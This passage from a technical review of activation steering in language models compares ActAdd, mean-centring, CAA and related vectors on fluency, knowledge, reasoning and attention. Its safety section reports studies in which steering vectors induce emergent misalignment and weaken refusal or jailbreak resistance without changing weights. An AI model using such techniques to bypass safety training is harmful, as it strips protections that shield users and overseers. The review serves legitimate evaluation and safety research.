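The measure has a weakness because the word lists and the vectors came from the same stories. A vector that merely promotes its dataset's vocabulary would score well even if the text stopped being a story. The printed examples suggest this matters. The fantasy vector turned basketball games into tales of witches, queens and immortal goddesses, and the science fiction vector introduced a lightsaber and an alien race. But the five examples steered towards sports contain no sport and are about swords, battle, death and strong emotion.

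This fits the sports vector's top tokens, such as "clenched" and "pounding". Subtracting other stories instead of web pages, as ojorgensen did, might have made the sports experiment work, but the paper does not test this.

The word "forever" points to the same problem. It recurs in the printed continuations from all three genre experiments and the loving vector, but not in the unsteered or ActAdd examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the target texts for all of these vectors, and subtracting the mean activation of web pages could not remove its style. I saw this pattern in only a few dozen examples, but it would be easy to check by counting words.

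The experiment also compares centred vectors only with an unsteered model. It shows that mean-centring can change a story's vocabulary, but not that it does so better than an uncentred mean or an ActAdd vector would. It also doesn't show that ActAdd can't be used for this task, since a blank prompt or a rival genre can serve as the counter-prompt.

A larger model seems to write better under steering. Given a sentence about a boy kicking a football, Llama-2 7B without steering wrote about his ambition to become a professional player. With the fantasy vector, it wrote that he found "a magical fairy" in the garden. The steered text is fluent and fits the opening, but it is only one example.

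### Naming a country's capital

The most precise result for mean-centring comes from function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. A function vector makes a model carry out a task without instructions or examples. For example, a model with a vector for capital cities should answer "London" when given only "England:".

The simplest way to make a steering vector for a task is to show the model several worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and average the resulting activations. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of ordinary text from this average and tested both versions in GPT-J on six tasks. At layer 15, accuracy averaged 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without.

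Nearly all of the improvement came from two tasks, naming capital cities and translating English into French. Centring helped only slightly with antonyms, capital letters, past tenses and plurals, and at some layers it did not help at all.

This test is more convincing than the other two because its tasks have right answers, so gibberish can't score well, and because the two vectors differ only in the subtraction. Postmus and Abreu later also found that centring raised accuracy on such tasks in GPT-J. However, Jorgensen and colleagues compared their vectors only with the simple average from Todd and colleagues, who recommend a more elaborate method. The 16.5-point gain therefore supports centring a mean, but it isn't evidence that a centred mean is the best function vector.

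It is not clear why centring helps at some layers and not at others. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the activations are most anisotropic, because the offset is largest there, but their measurements of anisotropy did not predict the gains. The offset may be only part of the explanation, or the steering strength may have suited the uncentred vector better at some layers than at others.

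### What readers notice

Classifiers and word counts can't show whether people notice the steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 native English speakers to rate text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model steered towards six emotions.

Their vectors closely resemble mean-centred ones. They ran the model on about 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average of the other classes' means. Those classes included neutral comments but were mostly emotional, so the reference was mostly emotional text rather than ordinary text, as with the grand mean that Xenos and colleagues used. They added the vectors at every layer, so their strengths, from 0 to 0.35, aren't comparable to a strength of 65 at one layer.

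The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Ten people rated the replies to each prompt, judging the intensity of all six emotions and how comprehensible the text was, on scales from 0 to 7. The average intensity of the target emotion was:

| Target emotion | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
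| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

Raters clearly noticed five of the six emotions. The exception was surprise, whose rating fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. Surprise had 5,839 comments, while fear and disgust, which responded most to steering, had fewer than 900 each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Raters disagreed about surprise far more than about the other emotions, so it may be hard to recognise in text.

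Comprehensibility started just under 6 and barely changed up to a strength of 0.15. At 0.25, it was 5.2 for fear and anger and 4.7 for disgust. At 0.35, it had dropped to 4.1 for fear and anger and to 2.8 for disgust, while text steered towards joy or sadness lost little. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which seems cautious for some emotions given their results. For fear, going from 0.15 to 0.25 nearly doubled the intensity and lowered comprehensibility by about half a point.

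The effect sizes in their abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers steered towards, across all strengths. They are easy to misread because they appear next to a sentence about moderate steering strengths. The effect sizes for strength itself are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. These average over all six target emotions, including those where fear or disgust should not rise, so the table of average ratings is the clearest guide to the effect.

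Steering the text towards one emotion also made it express others. With the anger vector at full strength, readers rated the text 3.10 for anger and 2.68 for disgust, up from 0.70 without steering. An automatic classifier found more disgust than anger in this text. For the other emotions except surprise, the classifier's scores broadly rose and fell with the human ratings, which gives some support to earlier studies that relied on classifiers.

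In Diallo and colleagues' examples, the vectors changed the content as well as the wording, although they describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone. Without steering, the 1980s family eats spaghetti and plays board games. With the anger vector at 0.2, the parents can't afford a washing machine and the children wear hand-me-downs. The text describes a life that might make someone angry, but the narrator does not sound angry. This may be fine for a story, but it would be a problem for a summary or a customer service reply that has to keep its facts.

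The study is the strongest evidence here that people can perceive the effect of steering with dataset means. The raters saw no text produced by simply asking the model for fearful or joyful writing, so the study does not show how well that would have worked.

### A later test against plain instructions

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) did compare several steering vectors with plain instructions, on 15 tasks in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The comparison also included the paper's own method, InstABoost, which increases the model's attention to the instruction in its prompt.

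One of these vectors, DiffMean, is the closest to a test of mean-centring, and Guardieiro and colleagues cite Jorgensen and colleagues for it. But it may not be the same method. Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the mean of ordinary text, whereas Guardieiro and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, group mean-centring with methods that contrast positive and negative examples. It is therefore safer to treat the DiffMean results as evidence about differences of means in general.

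They searched the middle layers and a range of strengths for each task, and kept only settings with acceptable fluency. The average success rates were:

| Method | Emotion | AI persona | Jailbreaking | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.043 | 0.160 | 0.006 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Plain instruction | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.000 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| DiffMean | 0.527 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.575 | 0.210 |
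| Random vector | 0.033 | 0.255 | 0.825 | 0.535 | 0.310 |
| InstABoost | 0.880 | 0.925 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

DiffMean worked well on emotions, which agrees with the human ratings, and helped somewhat with toxicity. On the persona tasks it did worse than no steering. A random vector beat it in three of the five categories, so there is little evidence that its direction captured the intended behaviour outside emotion.

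The DiffMean figures may be wrong, however. They are identical in every category, including the margins of error, to those of PCDiff, another method that builds its vector differently. The paper also says that PCDiff performs well on persona tasks, although its listed score there is 0.015. One row may be an accidental copy of the other. DiffMean's emotion score is the most trustworthy, because the text separately says that the method does well on emotion tasks. Even on those tasks, a plain instruction succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 53% for DiffMean.

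## Measuring the side effects

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still make the model worse at other things. To find out, an engineer has to compare the steered and unsteered models on fluency, unrelated knowledge, reasoning, relevance to the prompt and safe behaviour. The usual measures all have blind spots:

| Side effect | Usual measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fluency | Perplexity of the output under another model | Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can score well |
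| Lost knowledge | Accuracy on factual questions | Many tests need only one token, so they say little about long replies |
| Worse reasoning | Accuracy on problems with several steps | A right final answer can follow from wrong steps |
| Lost relevance | Similarity between embeddings of prompt and reply | A reply can share the prompt's subject without answering it |
| Less safe behaviour | Share of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | Gibberish can count as a harmless reply |

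The comparison is informative only at the layer, positions and strength that the engineer plans to use. ActAdd has two published tests of side effects, both at the same mild setting, and mean-centring has none. Most of the evidence therefore comes from later work on related vectors.

### ActAdd and unrelated facts

Turner and colleagues tested the model's unrelated knowledge with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences about everyday facts. The model has to supply a missing word, such as "water" after "A salad spinner is used to remove".

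They ran GPT-2-XL on every sentence with and without the wedding vector, and checked whether the expected word was among the model's K most likely tokens, for a range of values of K. The difference between the steered and unsteered models was negligible. They published the result only as a plot.

The test is easy to pass. Some of its sentences suit models that can use text on both sides of a gap, and Turner and colleagues note that these sentences give GPT-2 very little context. If GPT-2-XL can't supply a word even without steering, the test can't detect harm from steering on that word.

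The placement of the vector also helps limit side effects. "Weddings" and a space are one token each, so the row contains a single nonzero vector. If the researchers added it in their usual way, it fell on the first word of each sentence, which in the salad example is "A". The activations for "salad spinner is used to remove" would then have been unchanged at the steered layer, so steering could affect the answer only through attention to "A".

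### ActAdd and ordinary text

The other test measured how well GPT-2-XL predicts web text. Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from a copy of the model's training data, half of them containing at least one of the nine wedding words, and split them into sentences. With L for the average log-probability of a token, they compared the two models by

perplexity ratio = exp(L unsteered − L steered)

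A ratio below 1 means that steering improved the predictions. (The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced minus sign, which would make every ratio negative.)

They compared the wedding vector, at layer 16 and strength 1, with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence:

| Sentences | Ratio with the vector | Ratio with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Related to weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
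| Unrelated to weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding sentences, the vector made each token about 14% more likely on average, and the word about 12%. On unrelated sentences, the vector changed almost nothing, while the word made each token about 12% less likely. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, that 12% drop per token makes the whole sentence about 12 times less likely.

Turner and colleagues call this good evidence that ActAdd works at least partly by a different mechanism from adding a word. The figures for the vector show a well-targeted effect, but the large penalty for the word is harder to interpret because it may come from a single token.

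In the steering condition, the researchers put a space before each sentence so that the vector fell on the space instead of the first word. They also left out predictions at the positions they had changed. They don't say whether they left out the matching prediction for the prompted model, which is the first word of the sentence after "weddings". That word follows "weddings" awkwardly when the sentence is about something else. If "weddings" made the first word of a 20-token sentence 12 times less likely and changed nothing else, the ratio would be about 1.13.

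A single word placed before an unrelated sentence is a poor prompt. The comparison shows that ActAdd can be less disruptive than such a word, but it doesn't measure how disruptive a sensible instruction would be.

### What a mild vector can show

Strength 1 is strong enough to be useful. The same vector, added at layer 6, put wedding words into more than 90% of the continuations of a suitable prompt. The two tests show that a topic vector at low strength can leave the model's recall of common facts and its ordinary predictions nearly unchanged.

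These results cannot show that stronger vectors are as harmless. Other demonstrations in the paper used strengths of 5, 10 and 15, and "Love" minus "Hate" made text noticeably less fluent in OPT. Turner and colleagues did not test that vector or the anger vector for lost knowledge, and they say they did not examine reasoning. They repeated the perplexity test on GPT-J at several strengths and report similar effects, but again only as plots and only for weddings.

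Side effects need not grow in proportion to strength. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 1 in the model's scores, and each unit of strength reduces that lead by 0.2. The right answer still ranks first at strength 1, so accuracy is unchanged, but the runner-up overtakes it by strength 6. A test at strength 1 could therefore find no loss of accuracy just because most right answers have some lead.

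Steering can be strong enough to make the output incoherent. With a wedding vector at layer 20 and strength 100, GPT-2-XL wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it". Turner and colleagues say that, in their experience, steering can greatly increase wedding talk before the model loses general competence, but they give no measurements between these extremes.

They also report that the steered model became worse at predicting runs of null characters, invisible characters that sometimes turn up in web data, and they can't explain why. The researchers removed these runs from the documents before measuring perplexity. That is a reasonable way to clean text, but the ratio of 0.994 therefore leaves out the one kind of input on which they knew steering did harm.

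An average can hide such a loss even when the input is included. If one token in a thousand becomes 20 times less likely, the average log-probability falls by only 0.003, and perplexity rises by 0.3%. The loss hardly matters for null characters, but it would if the rare input were a programming language or a medical term. The researchers' token-by-token comparison is more sensitive. It showed that wedding words became more likely, but also that "Image" became about 30% less likely, "Apple" about 26%, and "journalists" and "Russian" about 20%. These words have no obvious theme, and since they are the most extreme of many tokens, some of the changes may be due to chance.

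### What can be inferred about mean-centring

Jorgensen and colleagues report no capability benchmark for mean-centred vectors. They measured only the intended effects, using toxicity, sentiment, genre words and accuracy on the tasks their function vectors were meant to perform. Any estimate of the side effects therefore has to come from measurements of similar vectors.

CAA is a natural comparison for mean-centring because its vector is also a difference of means. But CAA's paired questions cancel many differences, such as style or format, that unpaired texts can leave in a mean-centred vector. A mean-centred vector of the same length could therefore have more side effects, so CAA's results probably underestimate those of mean-centring.

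Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They took ten questions from each subject, rewrote them with two options, A and B, and measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct letter. The CAA vectors had no significant effect on this probability, though the results varied somewhat between behaviours.

This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50% on average. A model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 65%, and one that knows 20% would score 60%, so a ten-point loss in knowledge lowers the score by only five points. With 570 questions, a change of a point or two could also be due to chance.

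The test also applies the vector to very little of the model's output. CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, and a multiple-choice answer ends within a token or two. In an essay, the same vector would act on hundreds of tokens. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of open-ended text declined at larger strengths, in the ratings of both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range of strengths.

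### CAA against principal components

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares several kinds of vector on more tests. It uses vectors for eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and survival instinct, and measures their effect on RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (a mixture of language tasks).

One kind of vector was CAA's difference of means. Another was the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction in which those differences vary most. A third, which they call ITI, came from a linear classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

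| Model and vector | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, principal component | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, principal component | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −2.4 |

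On average, CAA barely lowered benchmark scores. The principal components lowered them severely in the smaller Llama model, but the size of the drop depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the components caused an average drop of under two points on every benchmark. In Gemma-7B, the average drop was about five points on RACE and seven on OpenBookQA.

Ding and colleagues also used different strengths, choosing the one that gave the most control on separate data, which was 1 for CAA and 20 for the other vectors (2 in Gemma). They don't report the vectors' lengths, so the principal components may have done more harm simply because they changed the activations more.

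The principal components caused more harm than CAA and gave less control. Averaged over the eight behaviours, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the answer that matched the target behaviour 56% of the time without steering, 72% with CAA and 43% with the principal component. Two of the behaviours have identical figures for this model, so one set may be a copying error, but leaving either out changes little. A principal component has no natural sign, so some of these vectors may have pointed away from the behaviour, and the search covered hardly any negative strengths, which would have reversed them.

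Ding and colleagues suggest that a vector does more damage when it overlaps with directions the model needs for other tasks. They measured this overlap as the cosine between the vector and the change in activation that would most favour the right answers on capability tests. For refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ITI vector lowered capability scores by 11 points on average, while the CAA vector did not lower them. Their cosines were 0.086 and 0.078 respectively, a difference too small to explain much. The difference in strength, 20 for ITI and 1 for CAA, seems a more likely cause.

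A single CAA vector can also reduce accuracy by much more than the average. In Gemma-7B, the vector for preferring immediate rewards lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 66% to 59%, although the average loss over all eight vectors was under two points. Engineers should therefore test the specific vector they plan to use.

### When the text falls apart

Neither benchmark shows what happens as steering strength rises. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured this in Qwen3.5-27B with another kind of difference-of-means vector. They made each vector by subtracting the original model's average activations from those of a finetuned copy on the same prompts. They then added the vectors to the original model's activations and had GPT-4o-mini rate each of 313 replies for coherence, from 0 to 100.

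| Strength | Replies rated above 50 | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4 |

At strength 1, a fluency test would have detected no problems. At strength 3, four in five replies were incoherent, and some were little more than a repeated formatting marker.

These numbers do not carry over to ActAdd or mean-centring. Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of the first 16 layers, and each vector already included the differences built up in earlier layers. Suppose finetuning adds one unit of shift at each layer. After 16 layers, the finetuned model's activations have shifted by 16 units, but adding all 16 vectors to the original model at strength 1 shifts its activations by 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 units, even before counting the changes these additions cause in later layers' outputs. Adding a vector at a single layer is much milder,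 even at strength 3. In a separate test with a different vector, strength 3 at four middle layers left all 313 replies coherent.

As steering strength increases, output quality can stay high at first and then collapse quickly, so one good result at low strength is little evidence that the next setting will also work well.

The collapse is also a problem for safety tests, because the replies were answers to harmful requests. At strength 5, none of them counted as both harmful and coherent, because the model could no longer answer anything. A table with only this result would make the strongest setting look safest, so a safety score needs a coherence score next to it.

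### Changes in safe behaviour

Steering can also make a model less safe while its text remains fluent. Cao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on unsafe examples from one narrow subject makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In all six open models they tested, steering the original model with vectors from a version finetuned this way made it give harmful answers across a wide range of subjects, without any change to its weights.

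The effect depended on where the vector came from. A control vector, made in the same way from a model finetuned on secure code, produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the replies were coherent. The study therefore does not suggest that a wedding or fantasy vector would cause broad misalignment, but it shows that a vector made from a dataset about one subject can have effects far beyond that subject. This is a reason to check the model's answers to unrelated requests whenever the target texts include unsafe behaviour.

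Steering vectors built for harmless purposes may still weaken a model's resistance to misuse. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of several studies, Li and colleagues found in 2026 that CAA vectors can make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Xiong and colleagues found the same that year for vectors meant only to reduce needless refusals or enforce an output format. Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random vectors can weaken refusal. This fits the high jailbreaking score of the random vector in Guardieiro and colleagues' comparison.

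Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning in their appendix on broader impacts that activation engineering might bypass safety training if that training only makes unwanted behaviour unlikely and doesn't remove it from the model. They hoped activation engineering could also restore safe behaviour after an attack, but they tested neither possibility.

An engineer who steers a chat model should therefore measure whether it refuses fewer harmful requests, which makes it less safe, and whether it refuses more harmless ones, which makes it less useful. The check matters as much for a politeness or enthusiasm vector as for a refusal vector, because eagerness to please and willingness to comply may well overlap in the activations.

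### Why a stable benchmark score is not enough

CAA vectors barely changed MMLU scores in the two studies above, but other researchers found that CAA vectors weakened resistance to jailbreaks. The experiments differed, so they don't prove that the same vector did both. The findings are compatible, though, because MMLU tests whether a model can identify right answers and contains no requests that the model should refuse. A model can therefore keep all its knowledge and still comply with more harmful requests.

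Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how steering affects reasoning, where errors accumulate over many tokens. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured this directly by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with CAA vectors for truthfulness, corrigibility, power-seeking and wealth-seeking. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 14.0%.

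A modest loss of accuracy at each step can cause a fall of this size. If a problem takes eight steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 96.5% of the time solves 75% of problems. If its accuracy per step falls to 78%, it solves 14%. A one-step test would show a drop of 18.5 points, compared with 61 on the eight-step problems.

In this experiment, however, the multiple-choice scores fell too, to about what guessing among four options would achieve. Accuracy dropped from 66.3% to 25.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 70.5% to 27.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

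The conflict with the earlier CAA results probably comes from differences in settings. Luo and colleagues chose whichever strength gave the most steering, regardless of side effects, and seem to have added the vectors at every layer. Ding and colleagues also chose strengths for control, but they steered at a single layer and tried CAA only up to strength 2. The models and some of the behaviours also differed. CAA therefore preserves capabilities in some settings and badly damages them in others, and the same is likely true of ActAdd and mean-centring.

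### How steering disturbs attention

Luo and colleagues also offer an explanation for lost reasoning. In each attention head, the model computes a query at the current position and a key for every position it can attend to. The product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention. If q is the query, k_j the key at position j, and d the length of these vectors, the score is

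s_j = q·k_j / √d

Their analysis concerns query-space steering, which adds a vector r to the query instead of the residual stream. With strength c, the score becomes

s_j + c(r·k_j) / √d

Adding the same amount to every score would not change the shares, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. What matters for two positions a and b is how much steering changes the gap between them:

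c·r·(k_a − k_b) / √d

If this is positive, attention moves from b to a. The size of the movement grows with c.

Luo and colleagues found that attention is usually concentrated on tasks such as mathematics and instruction following. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, more so as the steering got stronger.

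Suppose the focus tokens receive 80% of the attention and steering raises every tail score by 1 relative to the focus scores. This multiplies the tail's weight by e, about 2.7, so the focus share falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2.7), or about 60%. If steering raises the tail scores by 2, the focus share falls to about 35%. The important information is still in the prompt, but it then contributes less than half as much to the head's output as it did before steering.

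In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that the price of a pizza was missing from a mathematics problem, although the problem gave it. This error is consistent with the model having stopped attending to the number.

The obvious remedy is to remove every part of r that changes the gaps between scores. But query-space steering works only by changing those gaps, so a complete removal would leave no steering at all. Even a partial removal, of the directions that account for 20% of the variation among keys, eliminated most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower correction, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP):

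1. Run the unsteered model on a few hundred examples of ordinary tasks, and find the focus and tail tokens for each attention head.
2. Subtract tail keys from focus keys, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, so that it has little effect on the balance between focus and tail. It can still move attention from one focus token to another.
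4. Make this change only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the balance most, and use the original vector in the others.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows. The truthfulness score, from a benchmark called TruthfulQA, measures the intended effect of one of the vectors, and the other columns measure side effects:

| Steering | Truthfulness | Instruction following | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
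|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query-space | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query-space with SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and prevented most of the losses. The largest remaining loss was almost nine points, in mathematics. SKOP also helped when the model had to find a fact in a long text while steered to put its reply in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query-space steering and 88.2% with SKOP. This test covered only one model and one kind of formatting.

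There is fairly good evidence that attention causes the damage. Luo and colleagues tested the removed and retained parts of the vector separately in the most affected heads, and found that the removed part caused most of the lost capability while the retained part caused most of the steering. The examples for step 1 came from benchmarks similar to those in the final test, which could have made the method look better than it is, but examples from a single subject worked about as well.

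SKOP does not yet apply to ActAdd or mean-centring, because both add a vector to the residual stream, which changes the keys, the values and the input to the feed-forward layers as well as the queries. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. A mean-centred vector added at every generated token would shift the query at each of those tokens, so it could plausibly cause the same disturbance. ActAdd changes the keys and values at only a few early positions and does not change later tokens at the steered layer. It may alter how much attention those early positions receive without changing how the remaining attention is distributed until later layers. If so, it should harm retrieval less, but no one seems to have tested this.

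An engineer can test whether a steering vector interferes with the model's use of its context without inspecting attention scores. The engineer asks the model, with and without steering, questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as a price, a date or a name, and varies the length of the surrounding text. If accuracy falls more with steering as the text gets longer, the vector is probably interfering.

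## Finding out why a vector fails

When steering fails, the engineer needs to know whether the vector points in the wrong direction or was added at the wrong strength, layer or position. If the direction is wrong, the engineer needs new prompts or examples to compute another vector; otherwise, it is enough to search the settings again. The failed text often gives a first clue to the cause, but measuring how often a vector fails takes many prompts.

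### ActAdd's recorded failures

Turner and colleagues printed three failures in GPT-2-XL. One added "Love" without subtracting "Hate", and the missing opposite is a likely cause of the failure. Another added the wedding vector at strength 100. The resulting text was broken but still about weddings, with sentences such as "This is my wedding", so the direction was probably right and the strength too high.

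The third was an attempt to add a rule. In the positive prompt, the speaker claims to always follow the word "goose" with "AAAAHHHH", and the counter-prompt is "I can say goose". With this vector added at layer 10 and strength 7, GPT-2-XL continued a sentence about geese in New York City's parks with fragments such as "heeee-oh I'm gonna die". The vector may have added some of the shouting but not the condition that triggers it, perhaps because the vector is the same whatever the text is about, whereas the rule applies only after one word.

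The row's shape may also cause the failure. The rule has 14 words and the counter-prompt has four, so most of the row is a word's activations minus those of a padding space, and the row covers most of the sentence about geese. Writing the rule in the prompt itself would be a useful control. If GPT-2-XL doesn't follow it there either, the model probably can't follow such a rule, and Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill.

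They also tried five of their vectors on Llama-1 13B, at the same layers and strengths as in GPT-2-XL. Three did not work:

| Vector | Layer | Strength | Text from Llama-1 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | Compliments instead of abuse |
| "Love" minus "Hate" | 6 | 5 | Affectionate |
| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus the same without "NEVER" | 15 | 4 | A falling rock still hits the child |
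| "Anger" minus "Calm" | 20 | 10 | "a very lucky person" |
| Eiffel Tower in Rome minus in France | 24 | 10 | The tower is still in Paris |

The three failed texts are readable and show little sign of the vector, which suggests that it was too weak or added in the wrong place, rather than too strong. The settings came from a model with 48 layers and 1,600-dimensional activations, while Llama-1 13B has 40 layers and 5,120-dimensional activations. The same layer number is therefore proportionally further through Llama, and the same strength may give a different relative norm. The two models also split text into tokens differently, which could have moved the Eiffel vector's only nonzero part to another word.

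Both vectors that worked were added at layer 6. Five examples are too few to establish a pattern, but earlier layers are worth trying for the other three. Turner and colleagues don't report searching for new settings for Llama, so the failures show that settings don't always transfer between models, but Llama may still have a direction for anger.

The vector about people getting hurt is doubtful even in GPT-2-XL, where it counted as a success. In the steered text, the rock "was never talked about", which repeats the wording of the prompt and does not make the story less harmful. An engineer who wanted a gentler ending would need a different pair of prompts, whichever layer they used.

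### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how the effect of CAA vectors varies from prompt to prompt. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes.

For each prompt they computed the lead of the matching answer:

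lead = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

They measured the lead at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the lead rises from 1 to 2.5 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the steerability is 1.5. If the slope is negative, the vector makes the wanted answer less likely.

Every dataset had some prompts with a negative slope, and in several datasets nearly half the prompts did. A share near half can occur when the vector does almost nothing, because small accidental changes lower the lead about half the time. It can also occur when the vector works on one kind of prompt and backfires on another, as in some datasets where the prompts formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero. The changes are larger when the vector backfires than when it does almost nothing. Even when the lead falls, the model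 may still give the same answer.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters in their training pairs, the corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was "B", and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was "A". Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No".

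Balancing the pairs keeps the answer letter out of the vector, but the model may still respond differently to the vector depending on which letter marks the matching answer. Suppose steering raises the matching answer's lead over the other answer by 2 when the matching answer is "B" and lowers it by 1 when it is "A". A balanced test would show an average gain of 0.5, even though steering reduced the lead on half the prompts. Such format effects explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

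### When the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt contains a new instruction, which is a larger change than a simple rewording. They added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the system message or the user's message. In some tests, they made the vector with a system message that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message discouraged it.

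Datasets that steered well under the original prompts usually steered well under the changed ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means that the datasets come in exactly the same order. Rank correlation does not measure how much of the effect survives, so it would still be 1 if every effect fell by half. The average effect was smaller under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

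To measure the loss directly, the researchers divided the effect of a vector from the old prompts by the effect of a vector made from the new ones:

relative steerability = effect of the old vector on new prompts / effect of the new vector on new prompts

A value of 0.6 means the old vector works 60% as well as one made for the purpose. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem in practice because engineers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

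The datasets also ranked similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts. Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the dataset. If a vector still fails after a reasonable search over settings, changing the examples is therefore more promising than changing the model.

### Do the pairs agree with each other?

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the activations that a CAA vector would fail. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, making each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 prompts. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

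Their first predictor is the agreement between the pairs. With d_k for the difference between the two activations of pair k, and v for the average of these differences, it is

agreement = average over k of cosine(d_k, v)

The average alone can hide variation from one pair to the next, as two made-up sets of three pairs show. In each bracket, the first number measures the wanted behaviour and the second measures something else.

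| | Consistent set | Conflicting set |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (1, 0.2) | (5, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (1, −0.1) | (−1, 3) |
| Pair 3 | (1, −0.1) | (−1, −3) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Agreement | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Both sets give the same steering vector, which looks perfect even though the pairs in the conflicting set disagree. In that set, only pair 1 points in the direction of the average, and the other two pairs point away from it. Without pair 1, the average would be (−1, 0), the exact opposite. If the model represents the behaviour along pair 2's direction on prompts like pair 2, adding the average moves the activations on those prompts the wrong way.

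The length of v also gives a quick estimate of agreement. If all the differences have the same length L, agreement equals |v|/L, so a vector much shorter than the typical difference is a sign that the differences conflict. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, plots the lengths of the differences divided by |v|, and these ratios were closer to 1 in datasets where steering worked well.

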